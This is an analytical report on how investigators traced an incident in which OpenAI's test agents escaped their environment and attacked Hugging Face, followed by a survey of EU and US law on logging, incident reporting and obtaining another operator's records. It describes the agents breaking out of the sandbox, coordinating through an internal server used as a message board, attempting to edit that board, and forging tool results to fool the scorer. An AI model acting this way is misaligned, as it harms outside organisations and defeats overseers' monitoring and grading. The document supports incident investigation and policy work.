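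This case and others like it are only indirectly relevant to operators whose agents cooperate, because they mostly involve one developer's agents reaching an outside organisation that had never agreed to deal with them. There was no shared marketplace, no contract about logs and no grant of authority that investigators could check. Hugging Face was also clearly the victim, whereas the buyer and the supplier in the hypothetical purchase are both under suspicion. Even so, the records were split between companies, and the investigators had to combine them.

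### Who held the records of the Hugging Face attack

In its technical report, OpenAI says it was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws, on an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It had turned some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. The agents used software flaws and login details that other people had left exposed online to get out of the test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, into Hugging Face's systems.

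Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events recording the intruder's actions. The company used the log to reconstruct a timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, but could not tell from it whose agents had carried out the attack. By 16 July, the company had reported the attack to the police but still did not know which model had driven it, or even whether it was a commercial model or one that anyone can download.

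Part of the evidence came from a third organisation's systems. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored article by a security firm, Hugging Face eventually recovered records of about 17,600 actions from its own logs and from agent logs left on an outside machine that the agents had used as a launchpad. The machine belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer says in Khaleej Times' *How OpenAI's rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) that the customer's code was vulnerable and that the agents did not compromise Modal's platform.

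The security firm had its own evidence because it monitors public repositories, and the agents had stored files in two of them. It catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510, with upload times spanning 8 hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The copies cover only a small part of the attack, but an investigator could use them to check the companies' accounts because neither OpenAI nor its agents controlled them.

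OpenAI held the records that could explain why the agents acted as they did. These were transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and the storage of an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents had used this server as a message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate from one another.

### How OpenAI made the link

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Apparently, neither company knew then that OpenAI was responsible.

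OpenAI's own investigation began at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests in the research environment. Responders connected the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37, when they still had no sign of a connection to Hugging Face. The agents that set off the alert were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI reports that this activity played no part in the earlier compromise. The discovery was therefore partly luck, because the link to Hugging Face might have taken longer to find if no agent had gone on to attack OpenAI.

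The investigation led to an account on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents had stored files in this account, and OpenAI preserved them while removing them from public view. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says his favourite detail is that OpenAI found out it was responsible by asking for a precaution that the victim had already taken.

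The credentials served as a correlation identifier, although nobody had designed them for that purpose. They were limited evidence on their own because two intruders can steal the same credential. OpenAI therefore concluded from them only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account, and these three independent matches made a coincidence very unlikely.

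The match depended on OpenAI's choice to keep the files from the storage account, which a responder in a hurry might have deleted. It also depended on both companies' choice to share details of a live investigation, though neither could be sure that sharing was in its interest. OpenAI's report does not record when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname. If Hugging Face had noticed it by 17 July, an exchange of technical details that day could have revealed the link three days sooner.

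Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI noticed its agents' behaviour only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and someone had alerted the FBI, according to a later Reuters story in the Khaleej Times. OpenAI replied that the report contained inaccuracies but did not say which. Its own timeline is consistent with the report's main point, since the alert that led OpenAI to discover the behaviour came three days after Hugging Face announced that it had gone to the police. However, OpenAI had seen related behaviour before that.

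### The earlier warnings

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's report dates the main ones:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and several cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
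- On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had made the server unavailable, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The company writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how significant the communication between agents was. Yet responders had identified the board more than a week before the 5 July investigation. Different people inside OpenAI each had part of the information, which is a smaller version of the problem between companies.

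Even earlier, on 26 May, agents in an unrelated research run used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository and a small application on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack, but traces of it would have been in OpenAI's network logs and on Hugging Face's platform for more than six weeks before the attack.

OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim about its own system after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The claim is also little guide to how many false alarms the system would raise in an ordinary week.

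### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine how its agents behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI agreed on seven questions with the investigators and set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. The questions included which models were involved, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

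The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but had free access to OpenAI's models, which they estimated was worth roughly $400,000. They could question OpenAI's staff and spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for each set of data.

The repeated visits mattered because the first selection of evidence was too narrow. OpenAI initially provided about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search is more likely to find agents that took part in the attack than those that discussed it or declined to join. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the main message board, some of which were already in the first set. In total, the researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts and more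 than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

With both sets of records, the researchers could trace a message to the agent that wrote it and to those that read it. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. One agent had coordinated much of the earlier work. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received tasks from this coordinator, sometimes through other agents. Neither the coordinator nor the agents that passed on its tasks had authority to delegate.

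The agents chose their own names, which made them hard to identify. The researchers at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. A second agent had adopted a modified form of it. If the agents had belonged to several operators, such a mistake could have led an investigator to the wrong company.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from over a hundred in the private version, and the researchers paraphrased some others. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This indicates that OpenAI's control had limits, but readers still have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important.

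The researchers also knew while writing that a harsh report could discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say this affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, but not their main conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, criticises OpenAI for imposing such restrictive terms and taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wants the kind of access that transport accident investigators have. The criticism is fair about the scope, but the researchers had considerable access on the seven agreed questions, and OpenAI broadened it twice when they reported gaps.

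Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its report to the same extent. Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication or set out to confirm it. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike acted as an adviser to OpenAI rather than as an investigator publishing its own report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages and the outside report as 91, but the outside report covers a narrower subject.

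### Missing, false and late records

Wijk and colleagues could estimate how complete their evidence was because they had two records of the same activity, the board and the agents' transcripts. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. Much of the rest was probably missing because the agents' working environments had been reset or transcripts had ended early.

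Operators could easily use this test on each other's logs. It is weaker here because both sets of records came from OpenAI. The comparison could reveal a message without a matching transcript, but not an action missing from both sets. The agents also passed some files through outside services, which the board did not capture.

The transcripts also contained false entries. Some agents worked out how to make a tool call appear to return a false result, in order to convince the test's automated scorer that they had solved their tasks legitimately. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were small, obvious experiments, and the researchers could not rule out subtler forgeries that would be hard to notice.

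OpenAI reports, more reassuringly, that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts the outside researchers read, but Wijk and colleagues guess that a grading model would have used transcripts like theirs. The published reports do not resolve this. The question matters beyond this case because a recorder outside the agent's control is of little use if the agent can control what reaches it.

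Another weakness was that the transcripts showed roughly when each run began and ended, but not when each action took place. OpenAI told the researchers that it lacked the time and computing power to recover those details. The researchers instead estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The estimates were good enough for a history of a three-day attack, but they could not have shown which of two events came first when they were a second apart, as in the invented purchase.

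OpenAI also did not copy the message board until 20 July, although agents had gained administrator access to the server on 13 July. The agents could have edited or deleted messages in between. Wijk and colleagues saw attempts to do so but no successes, and considered a significant change unlikely, though they had no transcripts from that week. If OpenAI had sent regular hashes of the board's contents to a separate system, investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered the earlier messages.

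### Disagreement about the motive

Hugging Face had to infer the agents' motive from what they did in its systems. The company's summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI, which could read the agents' reasoning, describes the intrusion in much the same way.

Wijk and colleagues also read the reasoning but reached a different conclusion. They found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks within hours of starting the message board, three days before the attack. The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This affects what a developer should fix, because protecting the answers better would stop an agent that wants to steal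 them, but not one that already has them and wants to fool the scorer.

Neither company could determine the cause by replaying the attack. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model and removed its researchers' access to it. The outside team could not run the model either. That team estimated that the model ran about 95% of the agents involved. Restricting it was a sensible way to prevent further harm, but it also ruled out testing, for example, whether the agents would have attacked without messages from other agents.

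OpenAI offers two kinds of indirect evidence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. This suggests that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat. OpenAI also built a new test of how readily models attack infrastructure and found that the tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with its products' instructions and harness. Neither result shows what would have happened in July under different conditions, because the first is a correlation and the second comes from later experiments rather than a replay of the recorded runs.

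### Investigating with AI models

Both investigations covered far more material than people could read, so the investigators used AI models, but safety filters hindered both efforts. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, whose filters blocked its requests because the log contained real attack commands. Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable as the models that refused. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. At OpenAI, similar filters hindered the outside researchers until OpenAI gave them access without the filters.

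Hugging Face advises others to prepare for incidents by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. This form of forensic readiness is separate from logging. Without such a model, an organisation with a perfect log might still lose days finding a way to analyse it.

The outside team analysed the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the researchers could check. It missed a large amount of data in an early draft of one chart and invented differences between two datasets. Its analysis also tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

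Wijk and colleagues found no case of the model lying to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Checking a sample of the transcripts with another developer's model would have been useful. Such a check seems essential in a dispute between operators, because neither side has reason to accept an analysis by the other's model.

### Where the time went

For comparison, the table includes the two incidents that Goli contrasts: an OpenAI agent's access to an Australian government portal and the test at the UK AI Security Institute. It counts the Hugging Face attack from 11 July, when the agents first obtained secrets from the company's systems.

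| Interval | Dates in 2026 | Length | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack begins until Hugging Face cuts off access | 11–13 July | 2 days | Noticing and responding to signals in its own systems |
| Hugging Face cuts off access until it learns whose agents they were | 13–20 July | 7 days | Missing records: OpenAI held those that identified the agents |
| Attack begins until the alert that starts OpenAI's investigation | 11–19 July | 8 days | Records that nobody had searched |
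| Alert until OpenAI makes the link | 19–20 July | About 1 day | Searching files and comparing them with Hugging Face's findings |
| Link until OpenAI informs Hugging Face | 20 July | Same day | None of note |
| OpenAI's June alert until it makes the link | 27 June–20 July | 23 days | A decision not to stop the test, then a failure to see the significance of the message board |
| Access to the Australian portal until notice to Services Australia | 18 June–10 September | 12 weeks | Cannot be determined from these two dates |
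| Unusual traffic until containment at the UK AI Security Institute | Not compared | Within an hour, by its own account | None of note |

Missing records were the main cause of only one problem, the seven days in which Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Better logging at Hugging Face would probably not have shortened that period much, because the agents acted through other people's accounts and machines. A public contact point at each AI developer, where a victim could submit stolen credentials and hostnames for comparison, might have helped more.

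More recording would not have done much to shorten OpenAI's delays, because it already had the transcripts, the server's storage and two earlier alerts. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying behaviour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The second rule directly addresses the June failure, because it no longer leaves an unexplained alert to the judgement of whoever is on call.

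Hugging Face's own two days included a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests the weekend slowed its response.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the same day it made the link, and told the public the next day. Less is known about the other organisations involved. In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. It gave no dates for those notices. Its August report names Modal but still does not identify Organization 1, so outsiders cannot ask that company what its records show or when it heard from OpenAI.

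The wait in the Australian case was much longer, at twelve weeks. Most of a delay that long may come before the developer notices the incident, or after it notices but before it tells anyone. Regular searches of old transcripts would shorten the first kind of delay, and a fixed deadline for giving notice, whether or not the law requires one, would shorten the second.

The UK AI Security Institute avoided most of these delays because it was watching its own test when the agent misbehaved. It already knew who ran the agent, and it could both see the traffic and stop the run. An operator whose agent deals with another company's agent can watch its own side just as closely but can stop only its own agent.

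## Legal duties and grounds for refusal when one operator seeks another's records

OpenAI and Hugging Face could connect their findings because both chose to share them. The supplier in the invented purchase has less reason to help, since sharing its records could lose it an $18,400 sale. If it refuses, the buyer needs a legal right to see the records.

The law can oblige a company to keep records, report an incident to an authority, or hand evidence to another party, but these duties are separate. A supplier could keep perfect logs and report every incident on time without having to give the buyer its records, because statutes on logging and reporting generally give access to public authorities, not to the other side in a dispute. To get them, the buyer usually has to rely on a court or a contract.

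### Duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as "high-risk", which include certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems for sensitive uses. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, lists biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and access to essential services among these uses. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that buys or sells server hardware probably would not, so the Act's logging rules would not help in the invented purchase.

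The AI Act's logging rules are general, even for high-risk systems. Article 12, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires that a system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results, only for certain biometric systems. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it prescribes no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. A company could therefore comply with a log that omits much of what an investigator needs.

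Articles 19 and 26(6) require both the provider and the deployer to keep the logs for at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change that period. The "provider" here is the company that puts the whole system on the market under its own name, which need not be the company that supplied the model. Each company has to keep only the logs under its own control, so if an outside model supplier holds the only record of a model's inputs, Article 26(6) does not clearly oblige the deployer to obtain a copy.

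Under Article 21, national authorities can see a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, and they must treat the contents as confidential. The article gives no such right to a company whose agent dealt with the system. Sardianos and colleagues observe that the duties in EU law assume an operator that controls its own logs, rather than a record split between organisations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* makes a non-binding recommendation that developers and deployers make detailed records available to investigators on request.

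Article 25(4) is the closest the AI Act comes to a duty between companies. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools or services, specifying the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus amendments, adopted in July 2026, made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. But the article covers companies that contribute to the same system. The buyer and the supplier in the invented purchase run separate systems that exchange messages, so the article would not apply between them even if both systems were high-risk.

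### Duties to report incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities that enforce product rules. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, this duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An unwanted $18,400 order would probably not qualify, even if the loss counted as harm to property.

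A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the deployer instead. These rules do not require the deployer or the provider to inform the other agent's operator.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. Under Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, their providers must track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, which is the European Commission's unit for AI, and where appropriate to national authorities. Commitment 9 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out specific steps and deadlines for meeting this duty, including keeping documentation of an incident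 for at least five years. Signing the code is voluntary, and providers that don't sign must still comply with Article 55. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the code the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting.

California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These include deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty on large developers. A disputed hardware order falls far below the reporting thresholds in both laws. SB 53 also exempts the reports from California's public records law, so the buyer could not get one through a records request.

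| Reporting duty | Who has to report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Disputed: from August 2026 or from December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Since August 2025 |
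| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The deadlines in Article 73 start when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link to its system or finds one reasonably likely. Judging whether there is a link may be hard when another company holds much of the evidence, but the provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

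Article 73 also protects some evidence. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must investigate the incident after reporting it. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction helps preserve the original system, which counterfactual replay needs. However, once the provider has informed the authorities, it does not have to wait for their permission. In the invented purchase, neither agent is likely to be high-risk, so this rule would not stop the supplier from updating its agent or rewriting the product sheet the next morning.

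The buyer might try to use an authority's powers indirectly, by filing a complaint. Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and any AI system integrated into a very large online platform. The Office can act on a complaint, order a company to explain its system, and require it to keep data and documents. If the company ignores an order for information, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

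A complaint about the marketplace's resubmitting agent could therefore lead to a retention order if the marketplace is large enough. But the buyer would have to point to a possible breach of the AI Act, not just an unfair order. The AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act. It publishes the main content of its decisions on non-compliance, so the buyer might learn something from a decision but would not receive the logs.

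### Which EU duties the Omnibus postponed

The Omnibus postponed three sections of the AI Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the articles on logs, access by authorities and agreements with suppliers. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components. As of October 2026, no company has to keep logs under Articles 12, 19 or 26(6).

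Whether Article 73 already applies is less clear. Pustozerova and colleagues give its starting date as 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka gives the same later dates as for the logging rules. The bank's reading is probably right in practice, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, and until they apply there may be no "provider of a high-risk system" for Article 73 to bind. The wording still favours the earlier date, because Article 73 itself is in a chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone.

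The Commission's guidance does not settle whether one operator must give its records to another. The AI Act required this guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice of 26 September that year, asked for comments on a draft, ten months before the Omnibus. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says reporting is meant to give authorities an early warning of harmful patterns and to make providers accountable, and neither aim requires giving evidence to the other operator.

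Even after the later dates, the Act will not cover every existing system. It applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Agents change often, so many will probably lose this exemption quickly, but their operators may disagree about which updates count as significant.

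### Getting evidence through European courts

The EU's new Product Liability Directive creates a duty to hand evidence to a private claimant. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

Suppose a consumer's personal agent follows an instruction planted on a web page and deletes the family's photo archive. If the consumer sues the developer and presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs, as far as is necessary and proportionate. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective.

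The Directive also helps consumers when the logs are available but too complex for them to prove their case. If a consumer faces excessive difficulties despite the disclosure and shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court must presume the defect, the link or both. The developer can rebut the presumption. This rule would reduce the need for a counterfactual replay that only the developer can run.

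The buyer in the hypothetical purchase cannot use the Directive, because only natural persons can claim under it and it does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used exclusively for business. Its disclosure rule also applies only to the parties to such a claim, so it would not require an outside marketplace to disclose useful logs.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have come closer. It covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault caused what its AI system did. Sardianos and colleagues mention the loss of this presumption as one reason why technical evidence of causation matters. The disclosure rule would have helped the buyer only if the supplier's agent was high-risk.

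That leaves national law, which varies a lot. In France, for example, Article 145 of the Code of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures before a lawsuit begins if there is a legitimate reason to preserve or establish evidence. The buyer could use it to ask for a copy of the supplier's records of this negotiation. The buyer would have to specify what it is looking for, because French courts do not allow a general search through another company's files.

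### Getting evidence through American courts

American procedure gives the buyer wider access. In a process called discovery, each party to a civil lawsuit can demand documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders. The federal rules limit discovery to what is relevant and proportionate, taking into account the amount at stake and the cost of producing the documents.

The buyer's main problem is that the order was for only $18,400. A federal court can hear an ordinary contract dispute between companies from different states or countries only if more than $75,000 is at stake, so the buyer would normally have to sue in a state court, where the rules are often similar. Even there, lawyers and technical experts could easily cost more than the order.

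A company's duty to preserve evidence starts before discovery, as soon as it reasonably expects a lawsuit. If the buyer sends the supplier a letter describing the dispute and listing the records to keep, the supplier will find it difficult to deny that it expected a lawsuit. Here, the list should include the inputs and outputs of the supplier's agent, the edit history of the product sheet, and the server clock settings.

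The letter should go out immediately. In the interview with Help Net Security, Wityak warns that if evidence exists only in the memory of a user's device, anything the user does next can overwrite it.

If the supplier then loses the records because it did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and nothing can replace them, a federal court may order measures to make up for the harm to the buyer's case. The court may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to the supplier only if the supplier intended to deprive the buyer of them. A company that deleted its logs on schedule before it had any reason to expect a dispute has usually done nothing wrong.

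A model provider that is not part of the lawsuit generally has no duty to preserve records just because two of its customers are in a dispute over their agents. The buyer may need to get a subpoena or court order before the provider's retention period ends. Getting the records through the supplier is often easier. The federal rules cover documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and many courts include documents the party has a legal right to obtain from someone else. If the supplier can download its agent's logs from the model provider, the court can order it to do so.

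The best-known recent case about AI logs is *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, in which news organisations and authors sued OpenAI in New York. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The duty to keep new logs ended that September.

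The parties then disagreed about how much of a sample of 20 million conversations OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and produce only the conversations relevant to the claims. In November 2025, the magistrate judge ordered it to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. To protect users' privacy, the courts relied on the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details, and limits on who could see the data.

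The case shows that an American court can override a deletion schedule and a privacy objection. The buyer's request would be much narrower, since it concerns one negotiation between two companies. But the copyright claims were worth far more than $18,400, so they could justify far more work by the defendant. The preservation order did not cover OpenAI's business customers with zero-retention contracts, and a court cannot order a provider to hand over text it never stored.

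Discovery can also help identify an unknown operator. If the supplier's agent had used an account with a false name, in many courts the buyer could sue an unnamed defendant and subpoena the marketplace for the account details. That would work only if the marketplace had recorded who was behind the account.

If the marketplace's terms require arbitration, an arbitrator decides most questions about evidence between the buyer and the supplier. Evidence is harder to get from anyone who isn't part of the arbitration. American federal law lets arbitrators summon outsiders to a hearing and make them bring documents, but courts disagree about whether arbitrators can demand those documents before the hearing.

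### Records in another country

The buyer may be in Texas, the supplier in France and the supplier's model provider in California. The best-known laws on cross-border electronic evidence serve public authorities rather than companies seeking each other's records.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets a judge or prosecutor in one EU country send an order directly to a service provider in another, instead of going through that country's authorities as usual. The provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An authority can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension. The marketplace might count as a service provider under the Regulation because its users can exchange messages there.

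These orders are available only in criminal proceedings. A suspect or a suspect's lawyer can ask for one, but under the Regulation a company that says it is a victim cannot. The buyer could report the supplier's sentence about spending limits to the police as attempted fraud. A prosecutor would then decide whether to investigate and which records to request. An order for the content of messages generally requires an offence with a maximum prison term of at least three years.

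The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is also a tool for governments and gives a private company no right to demand data. It confirms that American authorities with a valid warrant or other legal order can make a communications or storage provider under US jurisdiction hand over data even if the servers are abroad. It also allows agreements under which authorities in other countries, such as the United Kingdom, can send orders to American providers in cases of serious crime.

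A related law, the Stored Communications Act, can prevent the buyer from getting records. It bars certain communications and storage services from giving the contents of messages to private litigants without the consent of someone entitled to give it. It is uncertain how far the Act covers companies that run AI models. This possible obstacle is another reason to ask the supplier to retrieve its own logs.

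The buyer can still use the channels for civil cases:

- If it sues in Texas, the court can send a request to France under the Hague Evidence Convention. France accepts requests for documents before trial only if they list the documents precisely and those documents are directly linked to the dispute.
- The Texas court could also order the supplier to produce the documents directly, if it has jurisdiction over the supplier. A French law forbids companies to send commercial documents abroad as evidence outside such treaties, but the US Supreme Court held in 1987, in a case involving *Aérospatiale*, that this law does not prevent American courts from ordering it.
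- If it sues in France, it can ask a federal court in California for an order against the model provider. Section 1782 of the US judicial code lets federal courts help parties to foreign court cases in this way, but the judge can refuse.

Each channel takes weeks or months, so the buyer should ask for preservation first.

### What contracts can and cannot do

Contracts can give one company access to another's records without a lawsuit. An audit clause lets one party inspect certain records held by the other. A preservation clause requires the other party to stop deleting records when it receives notice of a dispute. A cooperation clause requires it to assist an investigation, for example by answering questions or rerunning its agent.

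These clauses usually bind only the companies that signed the contract, a principle lawyers call privity. In the invented purchase, the contracts do not follow the route that the messages took:

| Relationship | Contract between them | Use to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer and its own model provider | Service terms | Access to the logs of the buyer's own agent, if the provider kept them |
| Buyer and marketplace | Marketplace terms | Only the records that the terms mention |
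| Supplier and marketplace | Marketplace terms | None directly, unless the terms let other members enforce them |
| Supplier and its model provider | Service terms | None; any right to the logs belongs to the supplier |
| Buyer and supplier | The disputed sale | Uncertain, because the buyer disputes that the sale binds it |
| Buyer and the supplier's model provider | None | None |

The supplier's model provider may also have promised to keep the supplier's data confidential, in which case voluntarily helping the buyer could breach its contract with the supplier. Relying on a clause in the sale contract to get the records would be awkward for the buyer, which says its agent had no authority to make that contract.

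A shared framework can solve much of this problem. The marketplace could require every member to accept the same duties and state that other members may enforce them. Many legal systems recognise such rights. In England, for example, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets someone who did not sign a contract enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it. A clause for disputes between agents might contain the following:

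- Any member can trigger it by sending a notice with the order number.
- The recipient has to suspend deletion within 24 hours and keep the records until the dispute ends.
- The records include the agent's inputs and outputs, its permission checks, its messages and the exact version of its model.
- Each member must obtain the same commitments from the companies that run its model and tools.
- If a member refuses, the person deciding the dispute may assume that the records would have supported the other side.

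This list, like the purchase, is hypothetical. Its fourth point is the most important and the hardest to achieve. A small supplier can promise to keep its own logs, but it may be unable to change a large model provider's standard terms. In that case, it would have to copy the inputs and outputs itself as they pass through its harness. The AI Act allows the AI Office to publish voluntary template terms for contracts between providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers, which could give marketplaces a starting point.

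When agents deal with each other without a shared framework, no contract contains such a clause. A company could have its agent ask for one before dealing with another agent, but an agent that plants instructions would have no reason to agree, and the buyer would then depend entirely on the courts.

### The supplier's grounds for refusal

Even if a court can order disclosure, the supplier may have legitimate reasons to withhold part of its records. The buyer will usually do better with a narrow request that takes these reasons into account than with a demand for everything.

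| Ground | What it can legitimately protect | Legal answer | What the buyer could request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Details of the supplier's staff and of people unconnected with the order | The court weighs privacy against the need for evidence | Entries about this order, with irrelevant names removed |
| Trade secrets | The supplier's lowest price and the instructions to its agent | The court restricts who may see them | The time of acceptance for the buyer, the rest for an independent expert |
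| Legal privilege | Advice from lawyers and some documents prepared for a lawsuit | The protection does not extend to the underlying facts | The original logs instead of the supplier's internal report |
| Fear of liability | Very little by itself | It does not excuse a company from a court order | An early exchange that neither side treats as an admission |

EU data protection law covers information about living people, not companies. Most of a negotiation between a purchasing agent and a sales agent therefore falls outside it, but employees' names and email addresses are covered. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), one party to a construction dispute wanted the other's register of staff on site. The EU's Court of Justice held that data protection law applies when a civil court orders a party to produce such a document, and that the judge has to weigh the interests of the people in it. The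 judge can limit what the parties see or order them to replace names with pseudonyms.

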